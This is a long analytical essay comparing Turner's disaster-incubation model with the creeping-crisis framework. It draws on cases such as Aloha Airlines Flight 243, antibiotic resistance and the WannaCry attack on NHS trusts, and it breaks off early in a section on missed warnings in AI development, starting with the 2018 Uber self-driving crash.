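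### The same drift in many industries

Studies of working organisations cover longer periods. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies on the normalisation of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. According to Barkett and colleagues, the review found consistent evidence in every sector of the conditions that encourage this normalisation, such as pressure to produce and false confidence from past success.

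So the pattern Vaughan described is probably not unique to NASA. However, the review was qualitative, so it is better evidence that the pattern exists in these industries than of how common it is. It also can't provide the missing comparison with factories that had no disasters. For that, researchers would have to choose organisations without knowing their safety records, look for the same signs in all of them, and then wait to see which ones had disasters.

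Because the pattern has been found in every sector, it is also harder to use as a warning. Aviation is on the list, yet airliners seldom crash. If safety standards drift in most organisations, and most of them never have a disaster, then drift alone is a poor guide to which ones are in danger. The real world would then be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They chose three disasters, including *Challenger*, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they write that such cases show how the process works but "not how often they end in failure". They also admit that the full evidence exists only after the failure it is supposed to predict.

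They do propose a partial test that would not need a disaster. Researchers could compare successive versions of an organisation's safety rules with events at the time. Changes that follow new safety information would suggest that the organisation is learning, while changes that follow a competitor's moves would suggest that its standards are slipping. The test could reveal drift as it happened, but not how likely it was to end badly.

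### Accidents without a usable warning

Even if incubation is real, some disasters may give no warning that people could have recognised. Downer calls one type an epistemic accident, which happens because a belief about a technology turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an eighteen-foot section of fuselage tore off the Boeing 737 as it flew between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant was swept out and died, and 65 people were injured.

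Boeing had designed the aircraft so that this could not happen. Metal straps divided the skin into panels 10 inches square. If the skin tore, the straps were supposed to redirect the crack so that one small flap opened and let the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around rivets, but believed none could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections.

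Boeing had also tested the design. It drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as intended. It then pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, equivalent to twice the aircraft's planned life, and found no major cracks.

But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and had spent years making short flights in warm, salty air. Faulty bonding let salt water between the metal sheets, where it caused corrosion and put extra stress on the rivets. Small cracks formed along a whole row of rivets. These suddenly joined into one long crack that the straps could not stop, so no single crack had to grow slowly to 40 inches first.

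Turner thought people's simplified beliefs mask warning signals. Downer replies that there may be no signal to mask. Before the accident, a tiny crack beside a rivet looked like ordinary wear. No test can perfectly separate the beliefs that will fail from those that will not. Engineers could not have reproduced every climate and manufacturing fault, or run their tests for decades, before letting anyone fly.

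Downer's argument limits Turner's model more as a means of preventing accidents than as a description of them. In one sense Flight 243 had an incubation period, since corrosion and cracks that contradicted the engineers' beliefs accumulated for years without anyone understanding them. Turner also recognised that sometimes nobody has the necessary information. But on Downer's account, there was no sign that a careful person could have been expected to interpret correctly.

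The case may not be quite that pure. The industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that made their skin crack, and the official investigators criticised Aloha's maintenance, though the airline protested that it had complied with all the rules. Hindsight also distorts judgements about whether a belief was reasonable at the time.

Epistemic accidents are more likely with new technology, because engineers have less experience with which to correct their theories, and they are likely to happen again until somebody finds the false belief. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners crashed within four months because metal fatigue had started at the corners of their square windows. The first aircraft fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out the cause until after the second crash. Listening harder to staff does little to prevent this kind of accident. Organisations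 can instead investigate every failure thoroughly and change designs slowly, as aircraft makers did when they kept using aluminium long after lighter materials became available.

### Using the model before a disaster

Turner's sequence starts to look clear only at its third stage, when the precipitating event reveals what has accumulated. Mike Lauder's book *In Pursuit of Foresight* (2015) reworks the theory to help managers look ahead.

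Before an accident, someone using the model can start with beliefs but not with a list of warning signs, because nobody yet knows what they are signs of. At the flour mills, a manager could write down the belief that cleaning the beams every fourteen days keeps the dust under control, then ask what people would notice if it were false. Filters would clog sooner, and the cleaner would need more time. The manager could look for both without knowing whether there would ever be an explosion. This helps when information is scattered or misread, but not with an epistemic accident, where the manager would probably not know what to look for.

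Such a method will also produce false alarms, and nobody knows how many, because researchers have not established how often incubating problems end in disaster. In the middle row of the table, 500 factories ignored complaints and 10 of them had a disaster. Preventing one disaster would therefore mean investigating 50 factories, even if every investigation worked perfectly. At £2,000 per investigation, that would cost £100,000, which is cheap. Closing each factory for a month instead, at £1 million per factory, would cost £50 million for each disaster prevented.

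The mill manager can therefore justify measuring the dust without knowing the true rate. Closing all six mills because the filters clog would be much harder to justify, unless the measurements showed dangerously thick dust.

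## What is a creeping crisis, and what did the idea take from Turner?

Suppose the manager of one of the flour mills measures the dust, finds it dangerously thick and tells head office. Head office pays for one extra clean, but a year later the dust is thicker than ever. Nobody missed or misread anything, so by Turner's criterion this failure falls outside the incubation network. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) set out to explain such failures in whole societies.

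Boin studies public institutions at Leiden University, and Ekengren and Rhinard are political scientists in Sweden. The three had been studying how the European Union copes with crises that cross borders. In *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (2021), a book of case studies they edited, they recall that many of these crises had such long histories that it was hard to say where incubation ended and the crisis began. Sweden's civil contingencies agency, which became interested in the subject after the 2015 migration crisis, paid for the research. The article came out in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but the group had already held a meeting on detecting creeping crises in November 2019.

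### The definition, clause by clause

They define a creeping crisis as a threat to a society's widely shared values or to "life-sustaining systems". The threat develops over time and space, and smaller events foreshadow it. Political and public attention to it varies, and the authorities do too little about it.

The opening clause is broad enough to cover antibiotic resistance, climate change and the build-up of personal data in the hands of companies, which are among the examples Boin and colleagues give. Unlike a disaster in Turner's sense, which is an event, a creeping crisis is a threat, so it can exist for years before it does serious harm and may never do any. To stop the term from covering every social problem, Boin and colleagues exclude chronic ones such as poverty, inequality and congested roads, because a creeping crisis is new and surrounded by uncertainty. They don't apply this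 exclusion very strictly, since the list of threats that opens the 2021 book includes growing inequality.

A creeping crisis need not develop steadily over time and space. The threat may grow, stall, shrink for a while and then jump to a place or system that seemed unconnected with it. In her chapter on antibiotic resistance in the book that Boin and colleagues edited, Alina Engström follows a gene that protects bacteria against carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics. The gene first turned up in a patient in India in 2007 and appeared in surface water in Indian cities in 2010. Less than three years later it had spread to other parts of the world. It also reached the High Arctic, where hardly anybody lives.

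A precursor event is a small, manageable incident that reveals a larger threat still developing, such as a minor earthquake above a gas field or a leak of customers' data. The contributors also use the term for some large events. Pakistan reported 8,188 cases of typhoid between 2016 and 2018, and nearly two-thirds were extensively drug-resistant. Engström counts this outbreak as a precursor event, though she concedes that minor ones are hard to separate from major ones. By an estimate she cites, drug resistance already causes 700,000 deaths a year and could cause 10 million a year by 2050. The current deaths may foreshadow something worse, but they are already a crisis for the patients affected.

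Attention can vary between groups as well as over time, and the book's contributors looked separately at experts, the media and politicians. Separating these groups helps reconcile the authors' conflicting descriptions. In the article they call a creeping crisis "an unrecognized crisis" that typically develops "under the radar", but they also write that a society may collectively recognise one and choose to ignore it. Both can be true if experts recognise the threat and politicians do not treat it as a crisis. By 2021 the authors put more weight on recognition, and wrote that the puzzling thing about creeping crises is that "we know they exist".

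In the clause about the authorities, "impartially" is evidently a mistake for "partially". Both the article and the book say that authorities address the threat "impartially or insufficiently", but the book's list of the definition's parts refers to a "partial or insufficient response".

A more serious difficulty is that the definition of a creeping crisis includes the failure it is supposed to help explain. A slow threat that a government handles well from the start does not count as a creeping crisis, yet Boin and colleagues want researchers to look for successful creeping crisis management. Somebody also has to decide what response would be enough, often before anyone knows how large the danger is. Boin and colleagues accept that many problems go away by themselves, and that a government that takes harsh measures too early may lose the public's trust.

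### Threat potential and attention

In 2001 Paul 't Hart and Boin sorted crises by how quickly they start and end. Fast-burning crises start and end quickly, long-shadow crises start quickly and end slowly, cathartic crises start slowly and end quickly, and slow-burning crises start and end slowly. The 2020 article uses "creeping crisis" as another name for a slow-burning crisis.

That typology covers how long a crisis lasts but not who takes it seriously. Crisis researchers disagreed about whether a crisis depends on anyone perceiving it. Some held that a crisis exists only when political leaders perceive an urgent threat and are deeply uncertain about it. Others, especially those who study disasters and infrastructure, treated a crisis as a real danger that researchers can measure, such as a flood or a cyberattack, whatever anyone thinks of it.

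The central idea of the creeping crisis framework is to combine the objective and subjective definitions of crisis. Its objective variable is threat potential, the damage a developing threat could do, and its subjective variable is attention. Boin and colleagues then ask why the two diverge.

The early history of AIDS in the United States is a good example. The disease had been killing people for years, but the Reagan administration began to define it as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. His death drew much more attention to the epidemic, though it barely changed the epidemic's threat potential. Something similar happened in the Netherlands in September 2019, when a killer shot Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against the leader of a criminal gang, outside his home in Amsterdam. Experts had warned about Dutch drug gangs for years,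 but politicians had not made organised crime a priority until then.

A long gap between threat and attention gives the authorities time to act, but little pressure to do so. The creeping crisis becomes a full-blown one once citizens, journalists and politicians all demand immediate action. They will also want to know why nobody acted sooner, and leaders can hardly reply that they had no time. The authors therefore expect creeping crises to reduce trust in public institutions, which need that trust when they ask people to follow emergency measures.

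Attention also affects the threat, but doesn't always reduce it. In a made-up example, a threat grows by 10 points a year. Every third year an incident alarms people, and the repairs they pay for reduce the threat by 15 points. After twelve years the authorities have dealt successfully with four incidents, but the threat is 60 points larger than at the start.

A response can also make a threat worse more directly. Several governments refused to take back citizens who had gone to fight in foreign wars. Yrsa Landström argues in the book that this left the fighters in refugee camps where more people may become radicalised, so a measure meant to keep terrorists out may increase the danger later.

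### Why attention lags behind

Politicians, journalists and voters can deal with only a few problems at a time, and they tire of each one fairly quickly. To explain which problems get attention, Boin and colleagues used two theories from political science that have no counterpart in Turner's model.

One is John Kingdon's theory of multiple streams. In the authors' summary, what the public worries about, what officials think important and what politicians want to decide mostly develop separately. A serious response needs all three to come together, which usually takes a "focusing event" that everybody notices. People with a favourite solution may spend years preparing for that moment.

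The other theory, by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, is more about power. Established institutions protect politicians from people who want to raise new problems. Those people can try to change how others see the problem, or take it to someone who was not previously involved. If enough attention builds up, a new agenda may replace the old one quite suddenly. On this theory, a threat may go undiscussed for a long time even though people have tried to raise it.

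The article goes too far in claiming that the characteristics of a problem "do not seem to matter much" to the attention it gets. It also says that an explosion or a large earthquake leaves little room for different interpretations. It seems more likely that slow threats get less attention partly because they are slow.

Unclear ownership is another obstacle. Governments have some specialists who control known risks, for instance through regulation, and others who take over when a crisis breaks out. A creeping crisis may be nobody's job, because it is neither an agreed risk nor an open emergency. Politicians also have reasons to wait, since they may have left office before anything happens. If they take on the problem, they have to admit that the threat is serious, perhaps explain why the government neglected it, and take the blame if the response fails.

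People often treat precursor events as the whole problem when they should see them as signs of a larger threat. Boin and colleagues compare this to a near miss at a busy airport. Once investigators have dealt with the inattentive controller, people stop paying attention, even though the underlying problem is that too many planes use the airport.

Whether people act on a threat also depends on framing, or how others describe it to them. Before the migration crisis of 2015, some Swedes took arguments for strong preparation as a sign of xenophobia, which made it hard to prepare properly. Calling a threat a crisis does not guarantee a response. The World Health Organization called antibiotic resistance a crisis, but Engström found that most countries had still not put it at the top of their agendas.

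A society's dependence on whatever produces the threat looks like the hardest obstacle to remove. In the Dutch province of Groningen, natural gas extraction caused earthquakes that damaged houses, but selling the gas brought the government a great deal of money. Alexander Verdoes and Boin conclude that the gas company NAM and the Ministry of Economic Affairs actively tried to keep the problem from attracting attention. NAM and the ministry long relied on compensation and stronger buildings while production continued, and the earthquakes became more frequent and intense. Residents lost trust in the state, which finally had to end production almost 50 years before the field would have been empty.

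Crowded agendas and distracting incidents can draw attention away from a risk without anyone intending it, but in Groningen two powerful organisations wanted people to ignore the risk. Calling all these cases inattention is therefore a little misleading. Dependence can also delay action without bad motives. For example, people who can't get clean water are unlikely to give up a cheap medicine that keeps them healthy today, even if its overuse will eventually make it useless.

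### What the authors credit to Turner

Boin and colleagues cite Turner's 1978 book often, and the main idea they take from it is incubation. They write that most scholars now see crises as the outcome of a process, and they correctly credit Turner with the name for its early phase. But they use the word more loosely than he did. In the creeping crisis framework, incubation is the period in which a threat grows, even if people notice it and fully understand it.

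Other readers have stretched the term in the same direction. Chris Ansell, who has written with Boin about crises, describes incubating factors in *Disaster Incubation* as "not necessarily hidden" but subject to neglect or fatalism. Turner offers this reading some support. Ansell quotes a summary of Turner by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, which lists a failure to pass bad news up to senior managers as one reason warnings go unused. Someone who holds back bad news presumably understands at least part of it, but the senior managers do not, so even this case depends partly on their ignorance.

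The authors' use of Turner is better supported when they cite him on beliefs that hide the obvious. Their example is the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940. Germany had respected Dutch neutrality in the First World War, so the Dutch did not expect an attack, despite plenty of intelligence that one was coming. This fits the rigid beliefs on Turner's list well. The authors also cite him when they write that ideological and cultural beliefs can create "blind spots" or make politicians unwilling to act. The blind spots fit his model, but a politician may see a threat clearly and still be unwilling to act on it.

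They also cite Turner for the observation that parts of an organisation fail to pass relevant information to one another. This simplifies his concept of the variable disjunction of information, which can arise even when nobody is careless about passing information on.

The authors are less accurate when they write that Turner talked about an "accumulation of energy", which lax organisational cultures make easier. His formula, which Tombs (1990) repeats in a paper on the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, is energy plus misinformation, but that energy does not have to build up. The steam in a boiler can stay at the same pressure for years while the people in charge become more and more mistaken about the boiler. In the abstract of Turner's 1976 article, which *Barry Turner* reproduces, it is the seven features he lists that accumulate unnoticed, not energy.

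Turner mainly described a growing gap between people's beliefs and the facts, rather than accumulating energy, so he did not supply the framework's idea of growing threat potential. A hazard sometimes grows at the same time, as the tip at Aberfan did, but his model does not require it to.

The authors also credit Turner's 1978 book with comparing hidden faults to pathogens, which lurk in a system, gather strength and eventually paralyse it. But in a 1994 article, part of which *Barry Turner* reprints, Turner attributed the term to James Reason, who he said had "subsequently" called these preconditions pathogens. He dated Reason's work to 1990, twelve years after his own book.

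The analogy has also changed. Reason's pathogens mostly lie dormant until something else combines with them, whereas those in the creeping crisis framework grow. Boin and colleagues base some of their advice on the growing kind, comparing public institutions to the immune system's T cells, which detect anomalies, judge whether they are dangerous and neutralise those that are. The judging is likely to be the difficult part, and although Boin and colleagues say it needs "a clear method", they do not supply one.

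The idea of a creeping crisis also resembles Turner's work in one way that is not credited to him. A precursor event that people treat as the whole problem works much like one of his decoy phenomena, such as the slurry at Aberfan. But a precursor event is a symptom of the larger threat, while a decoy can be a separate, lesser problem. An investigator who looks thoroughly into a precursor event is therefore more likely to find the real danger than one who looks into a decoy.

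### What came from Perrow

In the book, Boin and colleagues refer to "Turner's and Perrow's worlds of high-risk technology". That description fits Perrow's reactors better than Turner's cases, which were a colliery tip, a level crossing and a leisure centre. They took the ideas of complexity and tight coupling from Perrow, and they add that a fault in one system can affect another, as when trouble with American mortgages threatens Europe's common currency.

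Perrow's theory is an awkward source for an account of slow threats because, as Pidgeon had already objected, it has little to do with change over time. Tight coupling helps explain how a mortgage crisis reached Europe so fast, but not why bad loans had piled up for years beforehand.

### What the case studies found

The eight case studies in the 2021 book cover antibiotic resistance, the WannaCry cyberattack, foreign fighters, the collection of personal data, migration to Sweden, Covid-19, climate migration and the Groningen earthquakes. Boin and colleagues conclude that the responses were inadequate because politicians and the public paid too little attention, not because knowledge was lacking. In every case they easily found a well-funded network of experts who seemed to understand the threat and its consequences.

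Some of the cases only partly support this conclusion. Engström, Marte Luesink and Boin found that respected experts in the Netherlands and Sweden had slowed their governments' response to Covid-19 by sticking to the accepted science. Infectious disease modellers recalled that the early figures had looked to them like "a measurement error". Migration experts misjudged how fast people would arrive in 2015 and where they would go, and estimates of how many people climate change will displace remain very uncertain. In these cases, experts with good general knowledge had a poor understanding of the points that mattered most for a decision.

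Research on creeping crises partly explains why even sound knowledge may fail to persuade anyone. Experts who are honest about uncertainty tend to make cautious predictions, which seldom alarm politicians. Slow threats can also pass tipping points that nobody can predict, so an expert may be right about the danger but unable to say when it will arrive. Personal experience also matters. A Dutch medical professor who had studied the reports and pictures from China and Italy said afterwards, "You see it, but you do not feel it."

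The choice of cases probably made experts look better informed than they usually are. Most of the threats in the book were still developing, and researchers can study such a threat only if somebody already knows about it, so the book could not include a danger that every expert had overlooked in 2020. Turner could include such dangers because he studied them after a disaster had exposed them. Part of the disagreement between the two explanations may therefore come from when the researchers studied the threats.

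## Where do the two models explain the same failure differently?

An investigator finds an old warning in a file, with no sign that anybody acted on it. The manager who received it may not have understood it, or may have understood it well enough but had other priorities or no authority to act. Turner's incubation model mainly explains the misunderstanding, and the creeping crisis framework mainly explains inaction by people who understand.

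| | Incubation model | Creeping crisis framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who fails to act | Managers, inspectors and others responsible for a particular hazard | Governments, under too little pressure from voters and the media |
| What they lack | Understanding of what the events mean | Attention, and often a clear owner or the will to accept the cost |
| What researchers study | One organisation, or several that share a problem | A whole society and its government |
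| Triggering event | Essential, because it exposes the build-up | Not essential, because the threat can grow or fade without one |
| Ending | An inquiry leads to new beliefs and precautions | Often none that anyone can date |
| Evidence against it in a given case | Decision-makers understood the danger in time and still did little | Decision-makers acted properly once they understood the danger |

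The two models conflict over what people lacked, because if one explanation is right about a particular decision, the other is mostly wrong about it. Their other differences don't amount to a disagreement. A researcher can study both a society and the organisations inside it without contradiction. The differences over triggers and endings follow largely from the definitions, since Turner's disaster is an event and a creeping crisis is a threat.

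Neither theory is easy to refute as a whole. If managers had recognised the warnings, Turner could call the event an accident. If a government dealt with a slow threat well, the threat would not count as a creeping crisis. Researchers can still ask which theory better explains a particular failure, so the last row refers to a given case.

### Unnoticed by whom?

Somebody had often noticed the danger in Turner's own cases, although he wrote that events accumulate unnoticed. The council near Aberfan, for example, was worried enough to complain about the tip above it. In most of the creeping crisis cases, experts also know about the threat. The two kinds of case therefore differ in degree, according to how many people know and how close they are to the power to act.

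Suppose the cleaner at the flour mill realises that the dust has become dangerous. She tells the manager, who thinks she is complaining about her overtime. His misunderstanding explains why he does nothing. If he does understand, he may write to head office, where a clerk files the letter with others about cleaning costs. Turner's explanation still applies, because the directors don't know about the danger. It no longer applies once they read the letter, understand it and leave the matter until next year's budget.

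Saying that a danger was "known" is too vague. An investigator has to identify the person or body with the authority and money to change the precaution. This is usually possible in a company. In a government, one department may have the knowledge while another has the money and a regulator has the legal power. All three could understand the danger, but none could deal with it alone.

People can also understand a danger to different degrees. A director may know that flour dust explodes without knowing that it is building up at a particular mill, or may know both without having thought about who works there at night. A minister's speech or an entry in a risk register is weak evidence that anyone understood the risk.

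### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence is what decision-makers do when they receive the missing information before anything has gone badly wrong. If they act, they probably failed to act earlier because they didn't know about the risk, as Turner would expect. If they understand the information and still do little, the creeping crisis explanation fits better.

Both explanations can account for silence, so the reasons people give for delay help distinguish them. "It could never reach the houses" is a mistaken belief about the danger, while "we'll pay for it next year" accepts that the danger exists. Letters and minutes from the time are better evidence than later testimony, because people have a reason to claim ignorance after a disaster, when it usually looks more forgivable than neglect.

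An event can draw attention to a threat without teaching people much about its size, as Rock Hudson's death did for AIDS in American policy. When a government acts after such an event, lack of attention had probably been the main obstacle.

Action after a disaster is much harder to interpret, because people learn about the danger and start paying attention to it at the same time. What they do a few years later may be more revealing. If managers have changed their beliefs, the new precautions should last after attention fades, though a budget cut could still end them.

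Researchers could also compare organisations that received the same warning. Suppose 60 hospitals receive one, and interviews soon afterwards show that managers at 30 of them understand what it means for their own hospital. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Main obstacle | Acted, among the 30 that understood | Acted, among the 30 that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 27 | 6 |
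| Something else, such as money or priorities | 9 | 6 |

In the top row, explaining the warning properly to everyone might raise the number of hospitals that act from 33 to 54. In the bottom row, it would raise the number only from 15 to 18. These estimates assume the two groups are otherwise alike, but hospitals with better-informed managers may also have more money.

### WannaCry and the English health service

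On 12 May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It encrypted files so that criminals could demand payment for unlocking them. The *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that the attack had affected at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The report's first edition gave the number as 81, which Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report* (2017) repeats.

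The program locked staff out of their devices at 34 trusts. The other 46 were not infected but had their work disrupted, in some cases because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. NHS England estimated that the health service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No trust reported harm to a patient. The damage would probably have been worse if a security researcher had not accidentally found a way to stop the program that evening.

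The health service had received several warnings:

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Department of Health and the Cabinet Office told trusts to plan their move away from Windows XP, an old operating system, by April 2015 | About 5 per cent of NHS computers and equipment still used it in May 2017 |
| July 2016 | Two reviews warned the Department that cyber attacks could cut clinicians off from patient records | The Department had security work under way, but published its formal response only in July 2017 |
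| October 2016 | Ransomware hit the Northern Lincolnshire and Goole trust, which cancelled 2,800 appointments | WannaCry infected the same trust just over six months later |
| March and April 2017 | NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, told trusts to install a Microsoft update that would protect them | Nobody had a formal way of checking whether they had done so |

#### Misunderstanding at the trusts

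The evidence about the trusts mostly favours Turner's explanation. The trusts had received the information they needed, but NHS Digital concluded that they had generally not seen cyber-security as a risk to patients and had overestimated how ready they were. It attributed this to a "lack of understanding" rather than neglect.

That judgement needs some caution because it came after the event, from a body that had to go on working with the trusts. NHS Digital also found that the organisations that followed its advice mostly had fairly mature security already. Turner's explanation would predict this, but those organisations may also have had more staff and money. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole is an awkward case for Turner because, after its earlier attack, its managers can hardly have thought that computer failures did not affect patients.

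Some trusts also faced practical obstacles. Mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, and some scanners had Windows XP built in, so only the manufacturer could update them. A trust could disconnect such a scanner, but staff might then have to do by hand what the network had done automatically.

Windows XP may even have been a decoy phenomenon, although the auditors did not test this. Officials had warned about this obvious problem for years, but most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had issued the update in March. A trust that had replaced its last XP computer could easily have thought it was safe.

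#### Weak action at the centre

National officials understood more, and the creeping crisis explanation fits them better. The health secretary had asked for the 2016 reviews, and from 2015 the Department made £50 million available for central security services. By the day of the attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts, and none had passed.

The failure of all 88 inspected trusts should have worried officials about the other 148 as well. If even 12 of the 236 trusts had been good enough to pass, a random sample of 88 would have missed all 12 only about one time in 320. The sample was not random, because inspections were voluntary, but better-prepared trusts were probably more likely to volunteer. The rest may well have been in a worse state. However, an inspection that every trust fails does not help officials decide which ones need help most urgently.

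NHS Digital knew about the problems but could not order a trust to fix them. The Care Quality Commission and NHS Improvement, which regulate trusts, could require them to improve, but neither was mainly concerned with computers.

The centre did not know which trusts had installed the update, so a defender of Turner could reply that it also lacked information. But officials could have found out sooner by asking. On the day of the attack, they set up a formal check within hours and told trusts to reply by midnight, yet they had run no such check in the eight weeks after the first alert. They lacked the information partly because they had given the problem low priority. Inattention can produce the missing information that Turner described, so an investigator who finds that somebody did not know something should also ask how hard it would have been to find out.

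#### The start or the end of the crisis?

In Boin and colleagues' edited book, Maria Prevezianou explains the attack by limited political attention and a lack of ownership. Some of her evidence fits Turner better, because people can hardly choose to neglect a danger they are unaware of. She writes that national politicians showed little awareness of the threat and that many users did not realise how severe it was.

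Later events support her more strongly. Other malicious software, NotPetya, soon spread through the same flaw in Windows, and more than two years later WannaCry was still infecting computers that nobody had updated. The danger had been in the news around the world by then, so lack of information is a less convincing excuse, at least for large organisations.

Prevezianou concludes that WannaCry was a symptom of a larger crisis that is still developing. In Turner's sequence, the attack would be the precipitating event that exposed years of neglected updates, and the new checks and plans that followed would be cultural readjustment. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the attack ended one build-up of risk inside the health service but computers everywhere remained vulnerable to further attacks.

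Neither explanation fits the US National Security Agency very well. According to Prevezianou, the agency had probably discovered the flaw and used it for its own hacking for five years before telling Microsoft. It judged that the benefits of secrecy outweighed the risk to everyone else. Then a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool and published it in April 2017. The agency had paid close attention to the flaw and understood how it worked. It misjudged the risk, which Turner would count as part of incubation, but it also had an interest in leaving the flaw open.

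### What each model implies for prevention

If people lack understanding, the obvious remedy is to collect scattered information and help them interpret it. Pidgeon and O'Leary discuss how organisations can overcome obstacles to learning, using aviation's learning systems as their example. One such system is the British Airways Safety Information System. Duke (2001), in *A Long-Standing, Successful Aviation Safety Reporting System*, reports that the airline had used it for more than ten years to compile employees' accounts of safety problems.

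This kind of reporting is meant to address the variable disjunction of information. Suppose three crews on different routes each misread the same cockpit display. Each crew might blame tiredness, but an analyst who has all three reports may suspect the display.

The system works only if people report, and a pilot who expects punishment for a mistake will probably keep quiet about it. British Airways devised its system with the pilots' union, which presumably made it easier to trust. Anonymous reports also protect people, but investigators usually can't go back to the writer with questions. In a confidential system they can, because a few trusted people know who wrote each report.

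Even a good reporting system covers only events that somebody thought worth reporting. In *A Commitment to Change*, MacGregor and Höpfl (1993) write that British Airways wanted safety awareness to go beyond collecting data. Pidgeon and O'Leary's similar idea of "safety imagination" means deliberately picturing failures that the current rules do not cover.

Hospital managers could have done this before WannaCry by imagining a Friday afternoon without computers and working out which patients would suffer. They might then have seen cyber-security as part of patient care. The Department had a plan for a cyber attack but had not tested it locally. As a result, trusts reported the attack to several bodies, including the police, and with email down, staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

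Besides better information, a creeping crisis needs someone who is responsible for it, keeps paying attention to it and has the power to intervene. Boin and colleagues list four options for policymakers: monitor the threat, monitor and contain it, declare it a crisis, or ignore it and hope it passes. Ignoring it requires no decision, so it is the likely outcome unless someone is responsible for one of the others.

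An owner also needs a way to keep working on the problem when nobody else is interested. A legal deadline or a compulsory inspection can help, because it arrives whether or not the newspapers have mentioned the threat. The owner will also have to make other people give something up. After WannaCry, the £21 million that the health service set aside to improve security at major trauma centres came out of existing IT budgets.

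The same attack also led NHS Digital to build a portal for checking whether trusts had acted on its alerts. The portal fills a serious gap in information. But if it shows that a trust has ignored an alert, NHS Digital still needs someone who can order the trust to act.

Choosing the wrong remedy can do harm as well as waste money. Where decision-makers already understand the danger, a new reporting system may give them an excuse to wait for more reports. Where they misunderstand it, a person given authority over the risk may enforce the wrong precaution everywhere, which is what Turner meant by an anti-task. Suppose the government had given one official complete power over NHS computers in 2016, and that official had regarded Windows XP as the main danger. Trusts might have replaced every XP machine by May 2017 and still left most of the vulnerable computers without the update.

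### Can one process run inside the other?

The health service example suggests that the two models can be combined, with incubation taking place inside a creeping crisis. A government may know about a general threat and do too little about it, while organisations under its control misunderstand what the threat means for them.

Boin and colleagues come close to this view when they borrow Turner's ideas about blind spots and poor communication, but they do not explain how misunderstanding in organisations and inattention in politics affect each other.

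WannaCry suggests that misplaced confidence among trusts and inaction at the centre can prolong each other. Because the centre never checked whether trusts had acted, managers could go on believing that they were well prepared. This belief gave the trusts little reason to press the centre for money or help. Wide recognition of a threat can also be falsely reassuring. A hospital manager who hears that the government has a cyber-security programme may assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

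Almost any failure includes some misunderstanding and some neglect, so this combined view explains a failure only if an investigator can name who misunderstood what, and who understood but did not act. It should also lead to a prediction. For the health service, it implies that a clearer alert in March 2017 would have persuaded more trusts to install that update, but that many would have fallen behind again when the next flaw appeared. If the trusts had kept up to date from then on without any pressure from the centre, Turner's model alone would have been enough to explain the failure.

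Not every case involves an incubation period within a creeping crisis. Before 1966, politicians did not see colliery tips as a national threat they were failing to address, so the incubation at Aberfan happened without a wider creeping crisis. Antibiotic resistance is closer to a creeping crisis without an incubation period. Doctors and governments have known about the danger for decades, and it would keep growing even if every hospital understood it perfectly.

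The two processes can also occur in sequence. At the flour mills, Turner's model explains the years before the manager measured the dust, and the creeping crisis framework explains the year after, when head office knew about the danger but did little. Investigators of such a case should try to find out when the decision-makers understood the danger, since an explanation that works before that date will probably not work after it.

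## Have AI developers missed warnings in the way Turner described?

Checking Turner's model requires evidence of what people believed before something went wrong. For AI developers, some of that evidence comes from the companies and the rest from accident investigators, reporters and outside testers. Five cases between 2018 and 2026 give enough detail for a comparison: a fatal car crash, a product update that its maker withdrew, a mistake in training, an intrusion into a government website and a company's report on its own risks.

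An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, not from rules that programmers write. During training, the developer gives the model a huge number of tasks, scores its responses, and automatically adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called a reward, and a penalty lowers it. An evaluation is a test of the model, for example of its mathematics or of how it answers a dangerous request. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as running programs or using websites, over many steps with little supervision.

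Developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from its design, so they learn about it from tests and use. Their beliefs about its hazards therefore depend heavily on what they decide to measure.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, named her inattention as the probable cause. But most of its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), concerns what Uber had done in the preceding months, the period Turner would have examined.

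The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian away from a crossing might be trying to cross. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm. By then a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had programmed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only reduce the force of an impact.

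Three other safeguards might have helped:

| Safeguard | What Uber had done | Uber's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency braking that Volvo built into the car | Switched it off whenever the car drove itself | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| Immediate hard braking by Uber's own software | Delayed it, and ruled it out where it could not prevent a crash | The software might brake for false alarms |
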